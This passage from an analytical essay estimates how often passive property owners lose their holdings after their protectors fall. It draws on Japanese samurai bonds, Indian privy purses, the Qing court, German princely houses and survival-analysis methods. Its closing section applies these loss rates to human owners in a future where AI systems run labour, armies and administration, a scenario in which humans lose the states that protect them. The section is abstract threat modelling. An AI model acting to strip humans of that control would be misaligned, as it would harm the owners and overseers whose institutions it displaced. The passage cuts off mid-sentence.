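| Under 100 yen | 262,317 | 11.5 to 14 | 7% | 88–98% |

A samurai with an income of 30 yen a year might receive a bond for 14 times that, or 420 yen. At 7% interest, it paid 29.40 yen a year, or 98% of the old income.

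Another 35,000 people had stipends they could legally sell. They received bonds worth ten years' income, and the 10% interest was enough to replace the whole stipend. Nearly all these bonds went to Kagoshima, whose samurai had helped to win the civil war and were still heavily armed. This suggests the government gave its most generous terms to the samurai it considered most dangerous.

How much the samurai lost depends heavily on the starting date. By Nakamura's figures, the lords and samurai together kept about 42% of their pre-revolution income, or 35% after allowing for higher prices in 1878. Most samurai lost little if the count starts in 1876, so a historian who began with the bonds issued that year would miss most of the loss.

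Inflation then cut the value of the interest. In 1877 Saigo Takamori, a former leader of the government, led a rebellion of discontented samurai from Kagoshima. *The Inflation in the Early Meiji Era* (Shindo 1954) traces the inflation to the cost of defeating them, which the government met mainly with 27 million yen in new paper money and a loan of 15 million yen. A koku of rice cost 5.16 yen in 1877 and 10.49 yen in 1881. The average 7% bond paid 29 yen a year, enough for 5.6 koku before the inflation and 2.8 at its peak.

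The price of rice fell to 5.37 yen by 1884, so anyone who still had a bond regained nearly all the lost purchasing power. Most samurai could not wait that long. Their 29 yen a year was 8 sen a day, a third of a laborer's wage. By 1882 or 1883, in the areas for which Nakamura has figures, samurai owned only 18% of the bonds. The government had redeemed all the 7% bonds by 1891, but it probably paid most of the money to people who were not samurai.

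The former lords did much better. In 1869 the government had let them keep a tenth of their domains' revenue for personal use, which was often more than their households had cost. The 1876 exchange cut their income by more than half, but the average bond in the top group still paid about 3,000 yen a year. They pooled many of their bonds in their own bank, the Fifteenth National Bank, which paid dividends of 10% to 12%. It also lent the 15 million yen to fight the samurai rebels. Anyone who judged the settlement by the families still living on it in 1900 would have seen mainly these lords.

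### India's princes

About 560 Indian states still had hereditary rulers when British rule ended in 1947, among them the royal houses that Assadi cites. Over the next few years, nearly all the rulers signed their territories over to India. In return, 279 of them received a privy purse, a tax-free yearly payment. Together, the purses initially cost the government about 58 million rupees a year. A common formula gave a ruler 15% of the first 100,000 rupees of the state's revenue, 10% of the next 400,000 and 7.5% of the rest, up to a limit. Under this formula, the ruler of a state with a revenue of 2 million rupees would have received 167,500 rupees a year. The purses ranged from 192 rupees a year to 5 million for the ruler of Hyderabad.

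The princes had about as much legal protection as a government can give. Each had a signed agreement, and the constitution of 1950 guaranteed the purses and charged them directly to the national treasury, so Parliament did not vote on them in the yearly budget. Some princes also sat in Parliament. In May 1970, when the government introduced a bill to abolish the purses, P. K. Deo, the former ruler of Kalahandi, told the Lok Sabha (1970), the lower house, that he had a duty to oppose it because he had signed one of the original agreements. Another member objected that Deo was living on a purse himself.

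The bill needed a two-thirds majority in both houses. That September it passed the lower house but fell one vote short in the upper house. The next day, September 6, the president withdrew recognition from all the rulers. The order to the Maharaja of Gwalior, reproduced on the legal website Casemine, is one sentence long. The payments stopped immediately.

The princes sued, and on December 15, 1970, they won. In the leading judgment in *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India*, Shah (1970) held that the president's power to recognize individual rulers did not allow him to abolish them all. That day, members of the upper house asked whether the government would try again for a two-thirds majority or call an election (Rajya Sabha, 1970). Prime Minister Indira Gandhi called an election and won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house. In December 1971 Parliament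 removed the guarantee from the constitution.

Some princes argued before the Supreme Court of India (1993) that their agreements were contracts and that breaking them damaged the basic structure of the constitution. The court rejected the argument, and the princes received no compensation for the purses.

They had, however, been paid for about 21 years. If a prince discounted future income at 5% a year, the share of a permanent income's value that arrives in the first T years is

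1 − 1 / 1.05ᵀ

Payments for 21 years are worth 64% as much as a permanent income. But the purses were fixed in rupees and prices roughly doubled over the period, so a prince received about half the value of a permanent income with stable purchasing power.

Gandhi's party had split in 1969, and she needed left-wing support. Abolishing payments to maharajas was popular, which helps explain why the government broke its promise. By 1970 the purses came to about 48 million rupees a year, well under 1% of central government revenue, so cost does not explain the decision.

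The princes kept the property that their agreements classed as private, but they faced the same taxes and limits on landholding as other owners. In a Supreme Court of India case (2019), the heirs of the former ruler of Rampur disputed among themselves how to divide the private property that his 1949 agreement had left in his full ownership.

### The Qing court and its soldiers

Revolution broke out in China in October 1911. To end the fighting quickly, the republicans offered the ruling Qing dynasty terms called the Articles of Favorable Treatment, and the six-year-old emperor, Puyi, abdicated in February 1912. He was to keep his title and private property, stay in the Forbidden City for the time being, and receive 4 million taels of silver a year, later changed to 4 million silver dollars. A separate agreement covered the banners, the hereditary garrisons of mostly Manchu soldiers who had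 served the dynasty. The republic promised to keep paying their stipends until it found them another way to make a living.

The constitution of 1914 made both agreements "effective forever without change". Rhoads, in *Manchus and Han*, shows how little the court could do to enforce them. The republic placed the emperor's Palace Guard under its own army ministry. The guard's commander, Feng Guozhang, was friendly to the court but used the guard to build his own career. The next constitution, in 1917, left out the guarantee.

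The republic paid much of the money at first and then fell behind. In November 1915 it sent the court $700,000, almost a fifth of what it owed for the year. When Puyi married in 1922, officials apologized for not paying in full and sent $100,000, with $20,000 as a wedding present and the rest toward the debt. The household sold and pawned art to cover its expenses. Even if the republic had paid everything it owed until 1924, the court would have received only about 46% of the value of a permanent income, by the same formula as for the Indian princes. If the republic paid half, the court received 23%.

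The court itself put the agreement at risk. In July 1917 a loyalist general restored Puyi to the throne for 12 days. Several politicians and generals then demanded an end to the favorable terms. Duan Qirui, the general who had defeated the restoration, blamed it on the loyalist and left the terms in place.

Feng Yuxiang was one of the generals who had wanted to cancel the terms. In October 1924 he seized Beijing, and two weeks later his soldiers gave Puyi three hours to leave the palace. Feng cut the subsidy to half a million dollars a year, and the government apparently never paid even that. It also took the palaces and much of the art without compensation, and opened the Palace Museum there the following year.

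For seven years Feng had wanted to take away the court's home and income, and he did so as soon as he had the power. This is unusually good evidence that the court depended on its protectors.

The banner soldiers' stipends varied from city to city. In garrisons that had fought the revolution to the end, such as Xi'an and Nanjing, payments stopped at once. Garrisons that had negotiated a surrender usually received help for a few months. In Beijing, where Manchus were 20% to 25% of the population and hard for the government to ignore, the stipends lasted until 1924, but they shrank. By the early 1920s a soldier got about ten debased copper dollars three times a year.

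Few bannermen had another trade, because the dynasty had barred them from most other work. Some joined the Beijing police, but others sold their possessions. In the first winter after the revolution, many in the provinces starved or froze to death.

### German princely houses after 1918

Germany had 22 ruling dynasties in November 1918, and all of them lost power within a few weeks. Circolo Rosselli Milano's *When the German Left United to Expropriate the Princes* puts the assets of the largest, the Hohenzollerns, at several hundred million marks in 1913. Revolutionary governments took control of much princely property but mostly did not settle who owned it. The princes mainly demanded the return of palaces, forests and art that they said were already theirs. Their claims were hard to settle because many rulers had never clearly separated the family's property from the state's.

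The constitution of 1919 allowed expropriation only for the public good and, unless a national law made an exception, with compensation. This protection covered every owner, not just princes. The courts, whose judges had mostly begun their careers under the monarchy, applied it generously. The state of Gotha had confiscated its duke's estates in 1919, but in 1925 the country's highest court struck down the law and the family got them back.

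These rulings angered people who had just lost most of their savings to inflation and now saw former kings recovering forests. The Communists and Social Democrats proposed taking all the princes' property without compensation. More than 12.5 million voters signed the petition for a referendum, according to the German Historical Museum's *Fürstenenteignung*.

The government ruled that the proposal would change the constitution, so half of all eligible voters had to approve it. Opponents told their supporters to stay at home. On June 20, 1926, only 39% of the electorate voted. More than nine in ten of them supported the proposal, but the yes votes came from only 36% of eligible voters, so it failed.

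The opponents campaigned partly on fear for other people's property. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection, has a photograph of a nationalist rally in Berlin with a sign that reads "Against the robbery of private property". It is hard to tell how much this message mattered, because some people stayed at home out of indifference. Also, in villages where landowners had told everyone not to vote, going to the polls showed how a person meant to vote.

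Most states then negotiated settlements with the dynasties. That October, Prussia gave the Hohenzollerns 15 million marks and about 96,000 hectares, roughly 60% of the disputed land. It kept the rest of the land and most of the palaces. After the monarchy that had protected them fell, the princes kept much of their wealth because the republic's courts still protected property.

India's princes also had a constitution and sympathetic judges, but they lost their privy purses just over a year after winning in court. One difference is that Gandhi won the majority she needed, whereas the German left never came close. Another is that the Indian guarantee covered only 279 people, so Parliament could delete it without threatening anybody else's property. The German princes relied on the same article that protected every farmer and homeowner. India's princes similarly kept their palaces under ordinary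 property law.

This protection failed in eastern Germany after 1945. The authorities in the Soviet zone took all estates of more than 100 hectares without compensation, whether or not the owners were princes. Of the 22 monarchies, 11 had been almost entirely in what became the Soviet zone, so their dynasties lost the estates in their home territories. Nine had been mainly in the west, where the families generally kept their estates. The other two, Prussia and Saxe-Coburg and Gotha, had land in both areas.

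Half of the dynasties therefore lost most of their land at home within about 27 years of losing their thrones, and the immediate cause was a second change of regime. How well a dynasty managed its property had little effect on whether it kept its land. The family of Saxe-Coburg and Gotha lost its estates around Gotha but kept others in Bavaria and Austria. It had not planned for a Soviet occupation, but owning land under several governments saved part of its fortune.

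After German reunification in 1990, the Hohenzollerns applied for compensation and for the return of thousands of objects in public museums. The law excluded families whose head had substantially supported the Nazis, and historians disagreed about whether the last crown prince had done so. The family withdrew its compensation lawsuits in 2023 and reached a settlement over the objects in 2025. According to The Local's *Germany and last Kaiser's heirs agree to keep treasures on display* (2025), the collection contains 27,000 objects.

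Under the settlement, a new foundation owns the disputed art and keeps it in the museums. Public bodies appoint six of its nine trustees and the family appoints three, according to the Prussian Cultural Heritage Foundation's *SPK Board of Trustees approves agreement* (2025). The Prussian Cultural Heritage Foundation, which runs many of Berlin's state museums, contributed 1,685 works to the new foundation and gave the family 2,999 lesser objects, including 2,122 duplicate coins. The family also dropped most of its financial claims, according to The Berliner's *A royal retreat*. The dispute arose from unclear wording in the agreement of 1925–26, which left the ownership of some objects unsettled for almost a century.

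### Other former rulers

Other governments have made similar promises to rulers whose power they took over:

| Former ruler | What the new power promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Baji Rao II, head of the Maratha state in India, 1818 | 800,000 rupees a year from the British | The British paid until he died in 1851, then refused to pay his adopted son |
| George V of Hanover, 1867 | 16 million thalers from Prussia | Prussia seized the fund in 1868 and released its income to his son in 1892 |
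| The Korean royal family, 1910 | 1.5 million yen a year from Japan | Japan raised the sum and paid until it lost Korea in 1945 |
| The Wittelsbachs of Bavaria, 1923 | The income of an endowment made from former royal property | The endowment still pays the family about €14 million a year |
| The pope, 1929 | 1.75 billion lire from Italy, mostly in bonds, for the territory lost by 1870 | Italy handed over the cash and the bonds |
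| Constantine II of Greece, 1992 | Recognition of the family's ownership of several estates | Parliament took the estates in 1994, and a European court later awarded the family about €13 million |

These results are more mixed than those in Japan, India and China. Baji Rao was paid for life, and the Wittelsbachs have had their income for a century. But these cases are all prominent enough to appear in general histories, and a fair count would include every ruler who accepted such a promise in a given period. The German dynasties of 1918 and the Indian princes of 1950 come closest to full cohorts, but a single constitutional amendment ended all 279 Indian purses, so they provide little more evidence about the risk than one case would.

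Breaking a promise could also harm the government that made it. Baji Rao's adopted son, Nana Sahib, became a leader of the 1857 rebellion against the British. By then the British had saved six years of payments, and after they won they had no reason to resume paying.

The popes had turned down an Italian offer of 3.225 million lire a year in 1871, partly because accepting it would have meant recognizing the loss of their territory. A yearly payment would also have depended on every later Italian government. The 1929 settlement gave capital to the Vatican instead, and its financial adviser, Bernardino Nogara, invested part of it in shares, property and gold outside Italy. Only owners who receive capital can invest it abroad like this, and most samurai received too little to live on, let alone to invest across several countries.

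## Estimating how often passive owners lose their property

The fates of a dozen former rulers do not add up to a rate of loss. Neither do those of England's monasteries, France's bondholders and Japan's landlords, since each group has its own starting date and lost its property in its own way. Medical researchers have a similar difficulty with patients who join a study late, leave early or die of something else. Their methods also work for owners:

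1. Find a list of owners that somebody drew up at the time, and follow everyone on it.
2. Decide what counts as a loss before looking at the outcomes. A workable threshold is the loss of more than half of the property's real value without payment.
3. Add up the years during which each owner held the property, and divide the number of losses by the total.
4. If an owner enters the records late, count that owner's years only from then on.
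5. Count sales, squandered fortunes and extinct families separately from seizures.
6. Note who protected each owner, and how the owner was useful to that protector, as things stood before the loss.

### Owners, losses and years

The best lists of owners come from people who could not have known which owners would keep their property. Examples include tax surveys such as the one Florence made in 1427 and Henry VIII's valuation of the Church in 1535. A list compiled from family archives is much worse, because a ruined family seldom keeps its archive.

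Under this threshold, an owner has lost the property if the real value they still hold or have received in payment is less than half of the property's real value at the start. A fall in the market price alone does not count, because counting it would classify investors who overpaid for Japanese shares in 1989 as victims of expropriation.

The estimate for foreign bondholders depends heavily on setting the threshold for a loss at one half. The median default since 1815 cost them 42%, and a quarter of defaults cost them at least 79%, so between a quarter and a half of defaults count as losses. With a threshold of 40%, more than half would count. Repeating the count with several thresholds is safest.

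A loss from slow inflation has no obvious date, so it should be counted in the year the owner's real income falls below half its original level. With 3% inflation, a fixed income takes about 23 years to fall that far.

The annual loss rate is then

h = losses / owner-years

Suppose 200 owners are on a list and 40 of them lose their property over the next 50 years, after 25 years on average. The 160 who keep it contribute 8,000 owner-years and the other 40 contribute 1,000. The rate of loss is 40 / 9,000, or 0.44% a year.

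If a constant fraction h of the remaining owners lose their property each year, the fraction who still have it after t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. After a century, about 90% of owners still have their property if the annual rate of loss is 0.1%, about 37% if it is 1%, and fewer than 1% if it is 5%.

### Families that enter the records late

Researchers once reported that actors who had won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than less successful actors. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) explain that the comparison was flawed because winners had to live long enough to win, while the comparison group included people who died before some of the winners had won. A later analysis of the same data found no significant difference in survival.

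A family that first appears in the records when its title is 100 years old has the same advantage as the winners, because if it had lost the land in year 60, it would not be in the records at all. Alligon and colleagues simulated a registry that patients joined at random times, and 42% of the cases never appeared in it because the event happened before the patient would have joined.

The usual remedy is a version of the Kaplan–Meier formula, which multiplies together the chances of surviving each date on which somebody had a loss:

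S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for all the loss dates up to t

Here d is the number of losses on a date and n is the number of owners at risk. Owners are at risk only from the time they enter the records until they lose the property or the records end. The actuarial textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) applies the same rule to insurance data.

In an invented example, ten families each receive land from a king. Four appear in the records from the start, three first appear when their titles are 50 years old, and three when their titles are 100 years old. Three of the four early families lose their land, in years 20, 40 and 90. One of the families that first appeared at 50 years loses its land in year 120. The other six still have theirs when the records end in year 150.

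| Age of title | Losses | Families at risk | Share left | Share left if all ten count from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 | 4 | 75% | 90% |
| 40 years | 1 | 3 | 50% | 80% |
| 90 years | 1 | 5 | 40% | 70% |
| 120 years | 1 | 7 | 34% | 60% |

The better estimate is that 34% of titles last 150 years. Someone who saw that six of the ten families still had their land would conclude that 60% do. The 34% figure depends heavily on the four early families and on the assumption that they were typical.

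If no family had records from before year 50, the formula could estimate survival only for titles that had already lasted 50 years. *Efficient Cumulative Incidence Estimation in Biobank Studies* (2026) describes the same limit in medical databases that recruit people in middle age. The calculation excludes people who fell ill earlier, so it gives the risk only for those who were still healthy when recruitment began.

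One can avoid the problem by measuring survival from the date of the list instead of the date of the title. The surveys of English estates do this by following every sampled estate from the 1870s, however old it was. This gives a rate of loss for estates of mixed ages, which is often good enough.

### Sales, squandered fortunes and extinct families

Once a family has sold its estate, nobody can confiscate it from them. Sale, extravagance and the death of the last heir are therefore competing causes, meaning events that prevent the loss under study.

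A common mistake is to treat these owners as if they had only dropped out of the records and could still have their property seized later. Alligon and colleagues give an example from patients who had received stem cell transplants. When researchers treated patients who died as still at risk of a relapse, they estimated a 51.5% chance of relapse within five years, but the correct figure was 31.6%.

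The correct calculation multiplies the share of owners left just before each date by the fraction of them who suffer a seizure on that date, then adds up the results. If states seize 0.5% of estates each year and another 1.5% leave their families for other reasons, 13% of the families still have their estates after a century. A quarter of the other 87% lost theirs to seizure, or about 22% of all the original families. Anyone who ignored the other causes would get 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%.

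The 22% figure is useful for describing what happened to families as they really behaved, and the 39% figure for describing a trust that can never sell, spend its capital or die out, if it faces the same yearly risk of seizure as the families did.

That last condition often fails because owners sell when they see trouble coming. In the 1240s, English Jewish lenders sold bonds cheaply to courtiers to pay the king's taxes. A count that recorded these as ordinary sales would miss most of the damage, so a sale counts as a loss if an owner under threat gets less than half of the earlier value.

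Families that owned great English estates parted with them at a rate of 0.66% a year, but nearly always by selling at market prices. The rate of seizure without payment was close to zero.

### Protectors and their dates

"Had a protector" is too vague to record consistently. Huang's theoretical model of why property becomes safer, in *Legal Protection of Property Rights* (2024), gives a more useful breakdown of what owners rely on: their capacity to use force, their political power, the quality of the law, and private means such as guards or hiding places. For each owner, a historian can ask whether the family had armed followers, whether it had votes or seats in a parliament, whether courts ever ruled against the government, and whether the property could be moved. Land can't be moved, and in Huang's model it is easier to expropriate than machinery or other business capital.

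The historian also needs to date the answers. Suppose a family holds land for 120 years, its protector falls in year 100, and it loses the land in year 120. That gives 100 protected years with no loss and 20 unprotected years with one loss, a rate of 5% a year for the unprotected period. If the historian labels the family "unprotected" for all 120 years because it had no protector at the end, the rate appears to be 1 in 120, or 0.8% a year.

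The Academy Award mistake can also recur here. A family that entered Parliament in its third century had to keep its property until then. Counting all 300 years as years with political power wrongly credits that power with protecting the property before the family entered Parliament.

### Misleading samples and falling rates

The most serious error is to treat owners as independent of each other when one government can ruin them all. If n owners live in groups of m, and ρ measures how strongly the fates within a group go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely, the sample is worth about

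n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent owners. With 1,000 owners in ten states and ρ at 0.5, it is worth about 20. With ρ at 1 it is worth ten, one for each state. One amendment ended all of India's princely pensions, which puts ρ close to 1 for them.

A group's loss rate can fall merely because its most vulnerable members have dropped out, as the earlier table of protected and unprotected owners showed. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes the same effect among people, animals and machines. Survival figures alone cannot show whether individuals have also become safer, a point *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) makes about the fall in death rates after infancy.

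The departure of the weakest also makes protection look less valuable than it is. Suppose half of all owners are fragile and half are robust, and a protector halves everyone's risk:

| | Without a protector | With a protector |
|---|---|---|
| Annual loss rate, fragile owners | 4% | 2% |
| Annual loss rate, robust owners | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Average at the start | 2.25% | 1.13% |
| Average among those left after 100 years | 0.59% | 0.50% |

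After a century, protection seems to lower the risk by only 15%, because nearly all the fragile owners without a protector have already lost their property. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) describes the same decline in apparent benefit in a medical trial whose treatment always halves the risk of death. A historian who compares only old families will therefore underestimate how much protectors helped them keep their property.

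Even with no losses in n independent trials, a loss rate as high as about 3/n remains plausible. If the chance of a loss in each trial is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is still 5% when p is about 3/n.

England never seized its great estates without payment in the 105 years after 1873. Clemenson's 500 sampled estates contributed about 39,000 owner-years over that time. If those were independent trials, the highest believable rate of seizure would be 3/39,000, or 0.008% a year. But the estates all depended on one Parliament, so their outcomes weren't independent. Counting each calendar year as a single trial raises the limit to 3/105, or 2.9% a year. England's record alone can't rule out that rate, at which only about 5% of owners would keep their property for a century.

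Pessimists can make the opposite error by collecting famous confiscations. Suppose 1,000 owners lose their protectors and 200 of them then lose their property. If historians write about 90% of the owners who lost their property but only 5% of the others, a reader will find 180 losses and 40 survivals and conclude that 82% of owners lost their property, when only 20% did.

### Seizures of foreign companies

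Foreign companies in poor countries are the one group of owners for whom researchers have tried to count every seizure. Stephen Kobrin, a scholar of multinational business, built the main database. He counted the forced divestment of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year as a single "act", which keeps 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka from outweighing one huge oil company in Peru.

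Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, reports 598 acts of expropriation in 79 developing countries from 1960 to 1985, an average of one per country every three and a half years. But more than 300 regimes governed these countries, and only 28 of them committed 374 of the acts, or 63%.

These 28 regimes took foreign firms in every major sector, from banking to manufacturing. The 79 countries contributed roughly 2,050 country-years, so a foreign owner had about a 1.4% chance each year of facing the start of such a campaign. The true figure is a little higher because some of the countries were still colonies in 1960. The 28 cases were also not fully independent of one another. Kennedy argues that these regimes' seizures encouraged or pressured other governments to follow.

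Calculating a loss rate for companies from the 598 acts requires knowing how many foreign companies there were to begin with. The count also does not show what the owners received. Some analysts say the former owners in Morocco kept effective control of their businesses, so it is doubtful that they lost much.

Nineteen of the 28 regimes had come to power by force, including three that won independence through violent struggle. Kennedy thinks this is not a coincidence, because leaders who overthrow a government they consider illegitimate see no reason to honor its contracts. Testing this would also require knowing how many other regimes had taken power by force but left foreign firms alone. In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor repeated an earlier study and came to doubt that instability and expropriation were related at all. He suggests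 economic performance may explain more.

Seizures became much rarer in the 1980s. One of Kobrin's explanations was that governments had already nationalized almost all foreign mines and oil fields by 1976. If so, the fall in seizures is weak evidence that the remaining owners were safer, as in the example of fragile and robust owners. Seizures rose again from the mid-1990s to 2006, though not to the level of the 1970s, and mining and oil companies were again the most exposed.

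In 1992 Kennedy said it was very risky for Argentina to let foreigners buy into its state oil company, YPF. Argentina took back 51% of YPF in 2012 and later paid the Spanish company Repsol about $5 billion for the stake.

### Did losing the protector cause the loss?

Wars and revolutions often destroy a protector and an owner's property at the same time. If an invading army overthrows the king and burns the factories, the factory owners lose both, but they might have lost the factories even if the king had kept his throne. In a count of such cases, owners would always lose protection and property together, but this would not prove that keeping property depends on protection.

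The best way around this is to find a protector who was in danger for reasons unrelated to the owners. Indonesia's President Suharto, whose family and friends controlled large companies, was in his seventies in the mid-1990s, and rumors about his health sometimes reached the stock market. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, Fisman (2001) studied 79 firms during six episodes of these rumors between 1995 and 1997. Consultants in Jakarta had rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much the profits of the business groups that controlled these firms depended on political connections.

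In all six episodes, the shares of more dependent firms did worse. From July 4 to 9, 1996, for example, each extra point on the scale went with an additional fall of 0.95 percentage points, a gap of 3.8 points between the most and least dependent firms. The gap was wider when the rumor caused more alarm across the market. Fisman also checked whether well-connected firms reacted badly to any bad news, and found that they did no worse than others when Indonesia let its currency float in August 1997.

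A rumor only raises the chance that a protector will go. To estimate the effect of his actual departure, Fisman asked investment bankers how far the market would fall if Suharto died suddenly, and the most common answer was 20%. A fall that large implies the most dependent firms would have lost about 23 percentage points more than the least dependent ones. Fisman cautions that this estimate assumes a fall far larger than those he observed.

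Protection was clearly valuable to these owners, but a 23% loss is well below the threshold of one half. Investors probably expected the firms to lose government favors but keep most of their assets.

Suharto fell in May 1998, but Fisman could not use the event because the currency had collapsed, there were riots, the International Monetary Fund was imposing a rescue program, and few shares were trading. The new president was also an old ally of Suharto. A later study, *Does Democratization Promote Competition*, tries to separate these influences by also using the removal of the district mayors whom Suharto had appointed. The national crisis hit every district, but Suharto's allies lost local power at different times in different districts.

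In older cases, dates can help show why owners lost their property. England's Jewish lenders had lost most of their wealth before the king expelled them, so the expulsion cannot explain most of their losses. Germany's dynasties lost their thrones in 1918, but those in the east kept their estates until the Soviet occupation, so losing the throne cannot have been the whole cause of losing the estates.

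A change of ruler can even make property safer. Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014), in *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership*, model two groups that replace each other in power. The ruling group decides how far the law will protect property, but its decision takes effect only after a delay, when it may have lost power. Let w be the share of the country's assets that the group owns, and let π be the chance that it will be out of power by then. If it abolishes protection, it gains everyone else's income, 1 − w, if it still rules, and loses its own, w, if it does not. Its expected gain is

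(1 − π)(1 − w) − πw = 1 − π − w

A group that owns 60% of the assets and has a 10% chance of losing power expects to gain 30% of the country's income. If the chance of losing power is 40%, it expects to gain nothing, and a cautious group will prefer to protect everybody's property.

To test the model, the two economists used data on 110 countries from 2000 to 2009. They compared how often important officeholders had left their posts over the previous 20 years with business people's ratings of how secure property was. In less democratic countries with high inequality, more turnover went with safer property. In more democratic countries, turnover made no clear difference.

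The effect was modest. An extra 8 percentage points of turnover a year, a typical difference between countries, was associated with an improvement of about a fifth of the usual spread in property ratings. The result for unequal, undemocratic countries comes from only 23 of them. Polishchuk and Syunyaev also had no direct figures for what rulers owned, so they used inequality and the leader's time in office as stand-ins.

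Whether passive owners keep their property therefore depends partly on who replaces their protector. Rulers who own estates and expect to lose power one day have a reason to keep the courts working. The Bolsheviks lacked that reason because they had no estates and did not plan to give up power.

### Eleven groups of owners compared

The table applies the threshold of one half to the groups of owners described so far. An asterisk marks a rough entry.

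| Owners | Cohort and period | Share that lost over half without payment | Compensation | Protector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | At least 33 stock markets, 1900–2005 | About 15% of markets* | Almost none | Fell in all five markets that failed |
| Foreign bondholders | 205 default spells, 1815–2023 | 25% to 50% | Median of 58% | Fell in some cases |
| Domestic bondholders | Germany, France and Britain, 1914–1950 | All three groups | At most 12.5% in Germany, none elsewhere | Fell in Germany and France, stood in Britain |
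| English landowners | 500 great estates, 1873–1978 | Almost none* | Market price for most | Stood |
| Irish landlords | Tenanted land, 1880s–1922 | Few* | 70% to 110%* | Weakened but stood |
| Japanese landlords | Rented farmland, 1945–1950 | About 80% of the land* | About 3% if paid in 1949 | Fell |
| Rich American families | 297 families, 1982–2014 | No known seizures | Not applicable | Stood |
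| English endowments | About 3,900 bodies, 1500–1550 | About 91%* | None | The Crown stood and took the land |
| Jewish lenders and their communities | 936 European cities, 1100–1800 | Persecution in about 0.4% of years* | None | Often failed or turned against them |
| German dynasties | 22 ruling houses, 1918–1945 | Half lost most of their land at home | None | Fell in 1918 |
| Indian princes | 279 pensions, 1950–1971 | Borderline | About half the value, through 21 years of payments* | Withdrew its promise |

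Some of the bondholders and landlords in this table come from famous cases, so an average of the rows would be meaningless. But a few groups can be used to compare owners whose protectors stayed in power with those whose protectors lost it.

Shareholders are the most useful group for this estimate. Between 1900 and 1950, at least 15 countries with stock markets lost a war, came under foreign occupation or collapsed in a revolution or civil war. Shareholders lost everything in five of them (Russia, China, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland). In the other ten (Germany, Japan, Austria, Italy, Spain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway), they kept their shares, though these were often worth much less.

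On this count, five of the 15 markets failed after the protector fell. The number rises to seven if Germany and Japan are counted as they stood in 1948, before their markets recovered. If the five western countries that Germany occupied are left out because their own governments returned within about five years, the share is five to seven out of ten, depending on how Germany and Japan are counted.

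If the losses came within about ten years of the protector's fall, these shares imply annual rates of 4% to 11% for that period. While their protectors lasted, the same markets and the other 18 had no complete failures in very roughly 1,300 years of combined trading. By the 3/n rule, that record is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.2% a year.

Between 1900 and 2010, about 39% of countries passed a first law redistributing landlords' land, or 0.45% a year. Albertus found that more than 80% of redistributions outside Latin America took place when the rulers had split from the landed elite and faced few constraints. If landlords were unprotected in this sense in half of all years, which is a guess, the rate would be 0.45% × 0.8 / 0.5, or about 0.7% a year, without protection and about 0.2% with it. Many of the laws paid landlords or took only part of their land, so fewer owners lost most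 of their property than these rates suggest.

| Owners | Annual loss rate while the protector stood | Annual loss rate after it fell or turned away | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, 1900–1950 | None seen, up to 0.2%* | 4% to 11% for ten years* | Depends on which states count as fallen |
| Landlords worldwide, 1900–2010 | 0.2%* | 0.7%* | Rests on a guess about how often landlords had protection |
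| British bondholders, 1815–1950 | 0.7%* | No case | One country and one loss |
| German dynasties, 1918–1945 | No data | 2.5% | One occupying power caused all 11 losses |
| English endowments since 1500 | 0.45%, if the Crown was the protector | 18% for 12 years, if the pope was | Two kings' governments caused nearly all the losses |

Excluding the endowments, whose protector is open to dispute, owners with a protector lost their property at a rate of up to about 0.7% a year, and owners whose protector had fallen lost theirs at 0.7% to 11% a year. The two ranges meet at 0.7% because they cover different kinds of property. In the two groups that allow a direct comparison, the rate was at least four times as high for owners without protection, though for landlords this depends on a guess about how often they were protected.

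Extending the high rates over a century would overstate losses, because most seizures came soon after the protector fell. Owners who kept their property through the first years had often found a new protector, as the German princes did in the republic's courts. At a loss rate of 2.5% a year, about half of owners would still have their property after 27 years, as about half of the dynasties did. For shareholders, between 30% and 67% of the markets survived the first ten years.

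Owners whose protector is still standing face both the ordinary risk and the risk that the protector will fall. If a is the annual loss rate while it stands, f is the annual chance that it falls, and L is the share of owners who then lose their property, the total is roughly

a + f × L

The 33 stock markets had 15 falls in about 1,600 market-years, so f was about 0.9%. If a is 0.2% and L is between one-third and 70%, the total is 0.5% to 0.8% a year, and between 43% and 61% of owners would still have their property after a century. These values come from a half-century with two world wars, and f would be much lower for most rich countries since 1950.

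## Applying the estimate to human ownership of AI-era capital

The combined loss rate of 0.5% to 0.8% a year comes from owners who lived in states that needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did all the work, fighting and administration, human owners would hold the same kind of title under very different conditions. How well the rate applies to them depends on which past owners they would most resemble.

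### Choosing a reference class

No past group exactly matches human owners of AI-era capital. Absentee shareholders and widows living on bonds were just as passive, but they had working relatives and shared a country with millions of other people the state depended on. The table applies the loss rates from the previous section to a 30-year period.

| Past owners | When they would be a good match | Annual loss rate | Share who still own after 30 years |
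|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders whose protector stood | People still control the courts and armies | Up to 0.2% | At least 94% |
| Shareholders who faced the usual risk of losing it | Control changes hands as often as it did in 1900–1950 | 0.5% to 0.8% | 79% to 86% |
| German dynasties after 1918 | Owners lose power but keep ordinary legal rights for a time | 2.5% | 47% |
| Shareholders whose protector fell | New rulers owe the owners nothing | 4% to 11% for ten years, then up to 0.2% | 29% to 64% |
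| English endowments under the Tudors | The enforcer of the law takes the property | 18% for 12 years | About 9% |

The estimate ranges from 94% to 9% depending on the reference class, so choosing the class matters far more than counting more accurately. Rajan and Zingales's theory that replaceable owners are the easiest to rob supports using the lower rows, since nobody would be easier to replace than an owner who does nothing. But people control the courts and armies today, which puts current owners in the top row.

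The open question is whether they will stay there. Let F be the chance that human owners lose the states that protect them within 30 years, and L the share of owners who then lose their property. With the top row's 94% as the starting point, the share who still own after 30 years is roughly

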